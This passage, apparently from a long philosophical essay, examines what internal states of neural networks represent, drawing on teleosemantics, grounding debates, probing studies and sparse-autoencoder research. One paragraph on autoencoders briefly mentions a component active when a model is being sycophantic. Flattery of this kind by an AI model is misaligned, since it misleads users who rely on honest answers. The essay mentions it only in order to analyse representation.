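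This kind of information is everywhere, and it runs in both directions. Fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, but nobody thinks fire represents smoke. This kind of information also doesn't allow for error. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who puts on glasses that flip their view and so reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where the object is, yet their visual states carry just as much information about its position as anyone else's. The philosopher Fred Dretske used a stricter notion, on which a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a representation that always had to carry information in this sense could never be false.

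Use explains abstract contents such as addition or democracy better than information does, because they don't cause sensory states as edges do. But Chalmers thinks use often leaves content indeterminate. For instance, Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth drink and wash with their local liquids in the same way, so use can't distinguish H2O from XYZ if it includes only what happens inside the skin. Many recent theories therefore combine information and use.

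A system may also carry information that it can't use, or that it could use but doesn't. The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify an object, but identifying it takes a good deal of further processing. Baker and colleagues find that some researchers call a state a representation if it merely carries information, others require the information to be useful or in a usable format, and others require the system to actually use it. They don't rank these meanings, because each suits some kind of research. Problems arise when someone shows only that a state carries information and then draws conclusions that require the system to use it.

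### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into criteria for neural networks. Harding divides a network at some layer. The upstream part turns an input *s* into a list of activations, *h*(*s*), and the downstream part turns that list into an output. The pattern of activations over all the inputs in a task represents a property of the inputs if it meets three criteria:

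1. *Information.* The pattern carries information about the property.
2. *Use.* The network uses this information to perform the task.
3. *Misrepresentation.* The activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Suppose the language model BERT has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation assumes that BERT has an internal state that represents parts of speech, that its later layers rely on this state, and that the state was wrong here. On Harding's account, a state is incorrect, roughly, if the later layers process it in the usual way and so treat the input as having a property that it lacks. The standard of correctness comes from the task, since treating nouns as verbs will usually make the network's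 judgements worse.

Harding describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory, and the third is the most disputed. Chalmers regards it as a test that any good theory of content must pass, not as part of what determines content. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) drops it as redundant for its own purposes. Yetman also does without it, and offers four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but nobody uses that information to find their way, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

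Yetman requires the behaviour to be robust but does not require it to succeed. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. This works for maps because their makers have already settled what they depict. It is harder to apply to a network. Suppose a state in an email filter becomes active for spam, and the later layers respond by letting the message through. We could say that the state represents spam and the network misuses it, or equally that the state represents legitimate mail and is nearly always wrong. The filter fails just as reliably on either description, so something besides its present workings has to decide between them.

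### What a state is for

Teleosemantic theories hold that a representation's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. A thing's function is what it is supposed to do, which is usually the effect for which natural selection, or some similar process, favoured it. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump blood, because only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

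The same reasoning deals with cases that raise what Fodor called the disjunction problem, such as the frog's state that bees occasionally trigger. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a horse in poor light that triggers a brain state dogs normally cause. If the state exists because it helped to detect dogs, it represents dogs, so it misrepresents the horse as a dog.

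A state can represent something even if it is wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that an animal is better off raising many false alarms about predators, because a single miss could kill it. Suppose wind in the grass sets off the alarm twenty times for every time a predator does. The alarm is still about predators, because the animal would not have the alarm if it had only ever detected wind.

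Nicholas Shea's theory, varitel semantics, allows more kinds of history. It starts with a task function, a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. For example, a squirrel behaves robustly if it finds new routes to a bird feeder whenever the owner moves the obstacles. A state represents the condition whose correlation with it helps to explain how the system performs the task. Harding's criteria fit this theory well, because engineers train a network to do better on an explicit measure. But a modern language model goes through several stages of training with different measures, so it isn't obvious which measure determines its task.

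### Relations that mirror relations

On Shea's theory, structure can also help determine content. The distances between points on a map mirror the distances between places in a city, so someone can use the map to plan a route they have never taken. More generally, a set of states mirrors a set of things if we can pair them up so that whenever two states stand in a certain relation, the paired things stand in a corresponding relation. On a structural theory, the states represent the things at least partly because of this match.

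Such matches are too easy to find. Five states arranged in a line match five stations on a railway, but they also match five days of the week and five parcels in order of weight. Shea therefore requires the system to exploit the match, as a traveller uses the distances on a map.

Landau and Keren make a similar complaint about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh's team compared networks by checking whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in another. They found that larger and more capable networks match more closely, even when one processes pictures and the other text. They suggested that the networks are all approaching a model of the same reality. Landau and Keren reply that a shared arrangement of states doesn't show what any of the states represents. They also cite 2026 work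 by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that accidental similarity becomes more likely as networks grow. When Gröger's team corrected for this, much of the similarity disappeared, though some local similarities remained.

Landau and Keren are right that agreement alone can't determine content, but it can still be evidence. Two language models might agree because they learned the same turns of phrase. That can't explain agreement between a language model and a network trained only on pictures. Any such agreement that remains after the correction must come from something that pictures and texts share, which could be the world or people's habits in choosing what to photograph and write about.

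### The word "water", talk about water, and water

Suppose a language model has learned only from text, and one direction in its activation space, W, becomes active on passages about water. When W is active, the model assigns a higher probability to words such as "wet", "pour" and "boil". W might represent the word "water", people's talk about water, or water itself.

Imagine that we test W on 1,000 passages, of which 500 are about water. W is active in 98 per cent of these and in 2 per cent of the others, however the passage is worded and whether or not it is true. The passages also have these features:

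- Of the 500 passages about water, 350 contain the word "water", and the rest say things like "rain" or "the river". The word also appears in 50 of the other passages, in phrases like "the argument doesn't hold water".
- Of the 500 passages about water, 400 describe real water, and the rest are fiction or mistakes. In 100 of the other passages there was water at the scene, but the writer didn't mention it.

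| What W might represent | Passages where it is present | Of these, passages where W is active | Mutual information with W |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "water" | 400 | 344 | 0.27 bits |
| Talk about water | 500 | 490 | **0.86 bits** |
| Water | 500 | 394 | 0.25 bits |

W carries some information about all three. If we always chose the strongest correlation, W would represent talk about water. But by the same rule, the brain state that dogs cause would represent the pattern of light on the retina, which is closer to that state than the dog is and normally correlates with it better. Without such a rule, the information principle allows all three answers. Baker and colleagues accept a similar result for cells that detect edges. Judged by information alone, such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a bit of texture at once.

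The implications of the use principle depend on how far we follow W's effects. W immediately changes the probabilities of words. But if someone asks how to put out burning oil, W may also help produce the advice not to pour water on it, and the person then leaves the tap off. W seems to be about words if we stop at the probabilities, but about water if we continue to the person's action, or about XYZ if the conversation takes place on Twin Earth.

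Harding's criteria concern properties of inputs, so they most naturally support the answer that W represents that a passage is about water. W carries this information, and the later layers use it. If W became active for "the argument doesn't hold water" and the model went on to describe a leak, W would misrepresent the passage, regardless of any facts about actual water. Yetman's conditions can apply to features of the text or of the world, and Yetman deliberately leaves open which kind of feature language models represent.

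A structural theorist would look at W's neighbours. W may lie close to the states for ice and steam and far from the state for gravel. This pattern matches how the substances are related, but it also matches how people use the words. To decide which of these the pattern represents, we have to ask which match the model uses, and that is again a question about use.

A teleosemanticist asks which correlation explains why training produced W. Training rewarded the model for predicting text, with equal weight given to novels and chemistry textbooks. W would have earned the same reward if every writer had been consistently wrong about water, so its function seems to be to track what people write about water. But what people write about water is predictable largely because water behaves as it does. Both explanations are true, so the theory needs a further rule about how far back in the causal chain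 to look.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a footnote that philosophers worry too much about this kind of indeterminacy. They think a theory of content is a scientific theory and should be judged by what it explains. That is sensible if the choice is between water and H2O. But they also want to show that models trained on text can represent the world beyond language, so they can't leave open whether a model represents water or talk about water.

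### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière are responding to a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one symbol after another without learning what any of them stands for. A language model computes with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols, but it seems to be in the same position. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how its vectors could be about anything unless people interpret them.

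"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that "grounding" is also used for several other problems: how to connect a word to a sensory image, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding of it, or to an entry in a database. Each of these connections links one representation to another, so it leaves open how either connects with the world. For this reason, the paper rejects Harnad's own solution, which was to link symbols to sensory images.

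In the final version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the argument rests on two conditions from teleosemantics. It can be set out in five steps:

1. An internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying this information.
2. The information can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because other people have told them about it. Language models also depend on what people have written.
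3. Training is a kind of selection, because it strengthens internal states that improve the model's results.
4. Some training rewards answers for being true, so it strengthens states because they carry information about the world.
5. So some of a model's internal states refer to things in the world, and so do the outputs that those states help to produce.

Step 4 is meant to extend the account from talk about water to water itself. A model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and success at this depends only on text. But the model may have a further function that it performs by predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that feedback training can provide one. They imagine human judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more probable.

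Suppose many people write that water in a sink drains one way north of the equator and the other way south of it. A model that only predicts text does well to repeat this claim. But judges who know the claim is false will prefer an answer that denies it, so feedback training strengthens states because of how water behaves, and not only because of what people write. The model can still make many mistakes about water after such training, since states whose function is to get water right can also misrepresent it.

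The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that feedback training, a relatively marginal procedure, could determine whether a model's states have content, when models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states have content is a separate question from how impressive the system is. Quite simple animals, for example, have states with content. This reply is fair, but some of the oddity remains because feedback training covers some subjects much more thoroughly than others. A model might then have states that represent medicines, because judges checked its answers about them, while similar states represent only talk about medieval ploughs, because no judge checked its answers on that subject.

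Their other argument would avoid this result, though they are less confident of it. People can describe the same situation in many ways, so tracking the situation may be more efficient for a model than memorising the descriptions. Training would then select states that track situations, even if it rewarded only prediction. Their main example is a network that learned from records of the board game Othello and developed states that track the pieces on the board. They expect the argument to work only in limited domains like this one. One reason for caution is that the recorded and actual positions in an Othello game are the same, whereas written descriptions of water can differ from the actual water, and a model that predicts novels well has to track the water in the story.

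### Whether the judges' beliefs get in the way

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, questions both conditions. AI systems are trained almost entirely on texts and photographs that people made, so an argument is needed to show that their states represent the world and not just human representations of it. The abstract also doubts that training is the right kind of selection, because networks don't undergo natural selection and it is unclear whether training counts as genuine learning.

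The doubt about selection seems the less serious of the two. The training algorithm increases a weight because doing so reduces the error, so a state's effect on the error helps explain why the network has it. It is harder to say what the training selects for. If the judges believed the story about sinks, feedback training would reward the model for repeating it. Even when the judges are right, the reward depends on the facts only through their beliefs, just as SmartCredit's training depended on the assessors' opinions of borrowers.

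Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, goes further and argues that language models undergo selection only for adequate language and get their connection with the world from human raters. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining simple animals, which selection instead shaped for feeding and fleeing. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that the models' connection with the world comes through language but still counts it as a limited and derivative kind of reference.

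Children also learn many words by pleasing adults who already know them, and they end up talking about dogs, not about adults' opinions of dogs. But children meet dogs too, and a dog may bite a child whose parents wrongly thought it was friendly. The nearest equivalent for a language model is training in which no one's opinion decides the reward, such as when a program runs the model's code and rewards the model if the code works. The argument from feedback is therefore stronger for states about programs than for states about water.

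The ESPP abstract sets out three possibilities. Existing theories of representation might apply to AI systems as they are, which the abstract describes as unlikely. They might apply after changes that allow for indirect links and for selection by training. Or AI systems might need a very different theory, which could turn out to be a modified version of the old one or could undermine the case for studying networks with methods from cognitive science. If the changes fail, networks would represent only how certain groups of people represent things. Those representations would still have content and could still explain much of what a chatbot writes, but W would be about what people say.

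### Cameras and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model doesn't need a camera or a robot body to solve the problem, since a model that has only ever processed text can meet both of their conditions. They also argue that adding a camera or a body isn't sufficient, because the solution depends on what training selected the model's states to do.

Their example of a system that uses pictures is CLIP, a network that learned to match photographs with captions. Its states carry information about the things in the photographs, but its training rewarded only correct matches. So they doubt that its states have the function of tracking dogs rather than patterns in images and captions. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about Othello. If keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict moves, detecting dogs should be an efficient way to match photographs with captions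 about dogs.

Robots are a more convincing case. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps and a robot carries them out. The language model learns nothing from whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states represent. Other systems, such as RT-2, receive further training that connects pictures and instructions with the movements that achieve a goal. This training can select states because they help the robot grasp a cup, which is a physical object rather than text. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that recent systems of this kind are now the most interesting cases. They add that it is becoming harder to say what has the content when a model works with a memory, search tools and other models.

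### Swampman and a network set by chance

Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact physical copy of a man. This Swampman behaves as the man would. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so teleosemantics seems to imply that none of his states represents anything. Many people find this hard to believe, especially when Swampman appears to recognise a friend.

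Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a version with language models. One model goes through normal training. Another has never been trained, but by coincidence its random starting weights are exactly those of the trained model. Even for a network as small as SmartCredit, which has 150,000 connections, the probability of such a match is about 1 in 10 to the power of 722,000, assuming each weight takes up 16 bits and each bit is set as if by a fair coin toss.

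Proponents of these theories accept that if a model came to match a trained one purely by luck, its states would represent nothing. It would write the same sentences, but no process selected its states to do anything, so nothing makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. In a variant, a model learns to predict text in the ordinary way and then, by luck, comes to match a model that has also had feedback training. Its states would have whatever content prediction alone can provide, but none that depends on feedback.

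By contrast, on a theory that requires only present information and use, W has content in the lucky model from the first question about water onwards. W becomes active as soon as someone types that question, it correlates with talk about water as well as it does in the trained model, and the later layers use it in the same way. Harding's third criterion is harder to apply because it depends on what counts as the model's task. The lucky model can make mistakes too if users can set the task by what they ask, but not if only training can set it.

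Shea holds that Swampman has no settled content at first but soon acquires some as he deals with his surroundings and learns from the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière say the same of the lucky model, which would need only a short period of further training. This makes the theory easier to accept, but it also means, strangely, that the model's states would come to represent water even though its weights might hardly change, since it already answers as well as the trained model. An externalist can accept this, because the two hospitals' networks also differed in content without differing in any weight. But the content a state gains from its history doesn't explain what the lucky model writes next, because the model would have written the same without that content. The history does explain why the trained model has a state that works so well, whereas the lucky model has one only by chance.

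If Swampman's states at first represent nothing and later represent water, that change needs an explanation. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that no major theory can provide one. Wu distinguishes full representations from natural information, such as the information smoke carries about fire, and from statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data. A full representation stands for something, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it stands for, and it can be wrong by the system's own standards. In Wu's view, teleosemantics and its rivals describe how states get their contents in systems that already use representations, so they assume what they need to explain.

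Teleosemanticists have a partial answer. Selection can favour a cell that makes an animal move towards food, just as it can favour a heart, even if none of the animal's states represents anything yet. Teleosemanticists may then say that a state represents food once it exists because it had this effect, and that nothing further needs explaining. This doesn't meet Wu's demand that the system itself should in some way register its errors, but it isn't clear that every representation has to meet that demand, since the cells that detect edges probably don't.

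If Fodor's formality condition is correct, neither brains nor language models respond directly to what a state is about, which complicates Wu's contrast between sensitivity to content and sensitivity to statistical position. A model's later layers could be sensitive to content at most indirectly. They could be sensitive to water in this way, for example, if the numbers they respond to vary with water even when the wording, language or subject changes, and if their responses to those numbers are appropriate to water.

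## Evidence from reading internal states

Activations are numbers, so to find out what a direction such as W represents, an investigator has to match them with something already known, such as a list of cities or a collection of texts. An investigator using a probe starts from a known property and searches the activations for it, while one using a sparse autoencoder first splits the activations into components and then names each one.

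### Probes and control tasks

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a language model's activations carry information about parts of speech. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run many sentences through the model and record the activations for each word, a list of numbers *h*.
2. Get the correct part of speech for each word from a source outside the model.
3. Fit a simple classifier that predicts the part of speech from *h*, leaving the model itself unchanged.
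4. Test the classifier on new sentences.

A linear probe uses the formula

probabilities of the labels = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

*A* is a table of weights with one row for each label. To score a label, the probe multiplies the activations by the weights in that label's row, adds up the products, and adds the label's number from *b*. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

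In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) applied this procedure to ELMo, an early language model. Their labels came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English texts in which every word has one of 45 grammatical tags. The experiment therefore took the category of noun from these tags. As Chalmers points out, training a probe always requires knowing the truth about the property being probed. This is easy for a board game but much harder in realistic cases.

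A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the tags right. But a probe is trained on labels, so it might have learned the task from them without relying on anything grammatical in the activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang invented a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

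| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network is hardly better than the linear probe at real grammar but far better at memorising nonsense, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Even when Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's upper layers with an untrained network, the probe got 96.3 per cent right. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can do very well without any grammar in the activations.

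Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are too unlike language. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so a probe can do no better than memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74 per cent on the random tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that activations can't help predict random tags, when in fact they reveal which word is present, and the word determines the tag.

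A control task is therefore most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control, so they must have detected something besides position.

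### Places and dates

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) is the best-known attempt to read facts about the world from a language model's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They took the true coordinates from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and kept only places whose English Wikipedia pages had at least 5,000 views in three years. They also collected the coordinates of places in the United States and New York City, the death years of historical figures, and the dates of artworks and news headlines.

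Coordinates are numbers, so these probes predict numbers instead of labels. The fitting procedure looks for the weights *W* that make this sum as small as possible:

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖²

Each row of *A* holds the activations for one place, and the matching row of *Y* holds that place's true latitude and longitude. The first term adds up the squared errors. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places, and *λ* sets the strength of this penalty.

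Gurnee and Tegmark measured success by *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probes scored 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.84 for death years and 0.75 for headlines. More flexible probes scored hardly any higher. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned representations of space and time and had "basic ingredients of a world model."

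They also described another explanation, that the model might have a separate state for each country and no map. The probe could then learn from its labels where each country is and place every city at its country's centre. To test this, they left out one country at a time while fitting the probe. For each place in that country, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true location than it put the place itself. This share rose from about 7 to 16 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They took this as weak evidence that the model has a map of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert it into human coordinates.

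If so, latitude and longitude belong to the probe rather than the model. The probe's score does little to determine what the model represents. The sun is overhead one hour earlier for every 15 degrees a place lies further east. If we divide all the longitudes in *Y* by 15, they become differences in solar time from Greenwich, the best weights for longitude shrink by the same factor, and *R*² stays the same. The probe has therefore found solar time as successfully as longitude, and only the investigator's choice of column heading distinguishes the two.

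### What the text already gives away

Two studies from 2026 asked how much of this success needs a language model at all. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates from fragments of two to four letters in each name. Spelling is informative because, for example, many names ending in "-grad" are in eastern Europe. Garg calls the resulting score a floor and asks how much of the remaining range a probe covers:

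share = (probe's score − floor) / (1 − floor)

Applied to Gurnee and Tegmark's results for their largest model, the formula gives:

| Places | Probe on activations | Floor from spelling | Share of remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.91 | 0.61 | 77% |
| United States | 0.86 | 0.46 | 75% |
| New York City | 0.36 | 0.33 | 4% |

The New York result, 0.36, is within the margin of error of the floor, while the worldwide result clearly exceeds it. Names in the New York dataset often contain boroughs or numbers, and the probe may have been using only these.

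In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used a stronger comparison, fitting the same kind of probe to two language models, one of them the smallest Llama-2, and to several sorts of static word vector. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which words a given word tends to appear near. With these vectors, no network processes the name in context. The first two rows of the table use vectors for single words, averaged over the words in each name. In the third row, each vector belongs to one particular place.

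| What the probe reads | *R*², latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia vectors for words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia vectors for places | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Some of the associations behind these results are easy to recognise. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", and names of places further west have vectors closer to those of American university names such as "ucla".

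Llama-2 is clearly more precise, but Barenholtz finds that most of its advantage comes from getting the country right. Guessing that each place sits at the average position of places in its true country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted positions and the true ones was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The pattern is stronger for dates. Knowing only a person's century is enough for an almost perfect score, and no probe ordered people well within a century.

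Barenholtz also left out whole continents, and every probe then did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. This is a harsh test, since a probe trained on no places in the Americas has little information about how far west they are. But it shows that Gurnee and Tegmark's results for missing countries don't extend to missing continents.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how statistics about which words occur together can make dates and coordinates easy for a linear probe to read. In one test, the months of the year still formed a circle after all information about how often months appear near each other was removed, because enough other words vary with the seasons to put the months in order.

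Barenholtz contrasts representing the world with recording associations between words. The contrast helps explain how a model works, because a map supports inferences about distance that a list of countries does not. It is less useful for deciding what a state is about. Words have these associations largely because of where the places are, so an association between "Sydney" and "learnt" carries some information about Sydney's position. A state with this information might represent the city or only how people talk about the city. The same problem arose for W, and a higher *R*² would not solve it.

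Comparisons with untrained networks also help to interpret a score. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe could read the positions of Manhattan intersections from a trained model with an *R*² of 0.988. An untrained network of the same design gave about 0.53, presumably because its input already contained part of the answer. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the layer-by-layer work to models with extra training on geography, and finds the most precise locations in the later layers. Its nonlinear probe can find information that a linear one would miss, but Hewitt and Liang's results are a reason to check such a probe for memorising.

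### Truth, users and emotions

The same comparisons give mixed results for other properties. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark fitted probes that tell true statements from false ones. Garg could predict from the wording alone, with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy, whether statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were true, so a probe's success on them shows little. But when Garg fitted a classifier to the wording of these statements and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, it did no better than chance, while the published probes got 97 per cent right. Those probes therefore detected something common to both kinds of statement that did not depend on particular words.

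Other researchers trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's activations. The probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate, but a classifier given only the words of the conversations scored 92 to 98 per cent. A language model had written the conversations by playing users with these attributes, and it made the attributes obvious. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot represents its users.

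Barenholtz examined a claim that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the emotions of characters in stories. The original researchers had told the writer of the stories never to name the emotion, but a story about grief can still mention funerals and tears. Using similar stories, Barenholtz could identify the right emotion out of twelve from averaged word vectors 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding isn't enough to show that the model has emotion concepts, but does not claim that it lacks them.

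### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can only find properties that the investigator thought to look for. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to avoid this limit. They suspect that a language model keeps track of far more properties than it has units, by giving each property its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It rebuilds a list of activations *x* from a few components:

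rebuilt *x* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction in activation space, *b* is a fixed starting point, and each *f* gives the strength of one component for the current input. The strengths can't be negative, and most of them are zero. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the strengths, to reduce the average of

‖*x* − rebuilt *x*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + *f*₃‖*d*₃‖ + …)

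The first term is the squared error in reconstructing the activations. The second penalizes each active component according to its strength and the length of its direction. Suppose *λ* is 5 and an extra component would have a strength of 2 and a direction of length 1. It would add 5 × 2 = 10 to the penalty, so using it is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by more than 10. A larger *λ* therefore leads to fewer active components and a less accurate reconstruction.

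Nothing in the formula mentions bridges, cities or any other part of the world. The world comes in through the texts that produce the activations, and again when someone names the components. Naming has three steps:

1. Collect the inputs that activate the component most strongly.
2. Write down what those inputs have in common.
3. Check whether the description also fits other inputs that activate the component.

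### The Golden Gate Bridge component

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They fitted three autoencoders to activations from its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million components. On average, fewer than 300 components were active for any one token, and together these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, 65 per cent of the components were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

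One component was strongly active almost only for references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was more weakly active for similar bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. It was also active for photographs of the bridge, though the researchers had fitted the autoencoder only to activations from text. The component therefore doesn't just detect the words "Golden Gate Bridge", but it might still only detect when people are writing about the bridge or showing pictures of it.

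To test the name, Templeton and colleagues asked a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well it fitted about 1,000 examples. They did the same for the names of three other components, which were for brain science, transport and tourist attractions. The examples that strongly activated each component all fitted its name well. These four components are not typical, because they were chosen for meanings that seemed clear.

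Chalmers reports that when researchers amplified the bridge component, Claude began to talk obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge. This is evidence about how the component affects later processing, rather than about which inputs activate it. The two kinds of evidence don't always support the same name for a component. Chalmers discusses a component that is active when the model is being sycophantic. It may accompany sycophantic behaviour without representing sycophancy, just as people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery.

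Chalmers also finds it somewhat questionable to treat one Claude model's ratings as the truth about what another represents. If both models tend to confuse two bridges, the ratings won't show the mistake. People can check some of the ratings, as Templeton and colleagues did, but they can't check millions.

### Whether the names hold up

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Pythia models of many sizes with random ones, using several methods. They then fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations and automatically named the components. In many settings, these names scored about as well as names for components of the trained models.

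The names may still be accurate. An untrained network passes on information about its input. If the word "bridge" produces a distinctive pattern of activations, an autoencoder can find that pattern, and "the word *bridge*" correctly describes what activates it. But nothing in the network has the function of tracking bridges, and the network doesn't use the pattern to perform any task. A good score therefore shows that a component carries information about something, and most theories of content require more. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks and tests of how abstract a component is. The bridge component would probably do well on a test of abstraction, because it responds alike to a photograph of the bridge and to its name, and there is no reason to expect that of an untrained network.

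A second difficulty is that there is no single list of components to name. Williams and colleagues discuss "feature splitting", in which an experimenter's choices affect how many components there are and how specific they are. A small autoencoder might have one component for famous bridges, while a larger one has a component for each bridge. Williams and colleagues doubt that one list must be the true one. Different lists may suit different purposes, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level.

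The choice of texts matters for a similar reason. The formula above averages over the texts the researchers supply, so a component is worth having only if it reduces the error on enough of them. An autoencoder fitted to activations from medical records would be unlikely to have a component for the Golden Gate Bridge, even if the model can describe the bridge. Chalmers notes that only just over half of London's boroughs had their own components in the Claude study, and that a larger autoencoder with more training might find others. So the lack of a component for something is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

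This is a bigger worry for internalists who hope to read content off internal structure alone than it is for externalists. The direction for the Golden Gate Bridge is one of countless real directions in Claude's activation space, and the autoencoder selected it partly because of the texts it was trained on. An internalist can reply that the model's later layers also treat some directions differently from others, and that this should settle which directions count. But an autoencoder fitted to one layer doesn't test how later layers treat those directions.

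### Putting activations into words

Researchers can also train a language model to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. During training, they use activations from texts whose contents they know and reward answers that fit those texts.

Such a describer is in effect a probe whose labels are sentences. Its words have whatever meaning a language model's words have, perhaps inherited from English speakers. But the standard for whether a sentence correctly describes an activation comes from the texts the researchers chose for training.

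A describer can also add information that wasn't in the activations. Suppose it is given activations from a sentence that mentions Robespierre, and it outputs, "This is about the French Revolution." The activations may have contained only the name, and the describer may have added the revolution from its own training. Hewitt and Liang's worry about powerful probes is more serious here, because a language model stores far more information than a probe with 1,000 units. Garg's method suggests testing this by giving a describer only the name "Robespierre". If its answers are equally good, the original answers are little evidence of what the activations contained.

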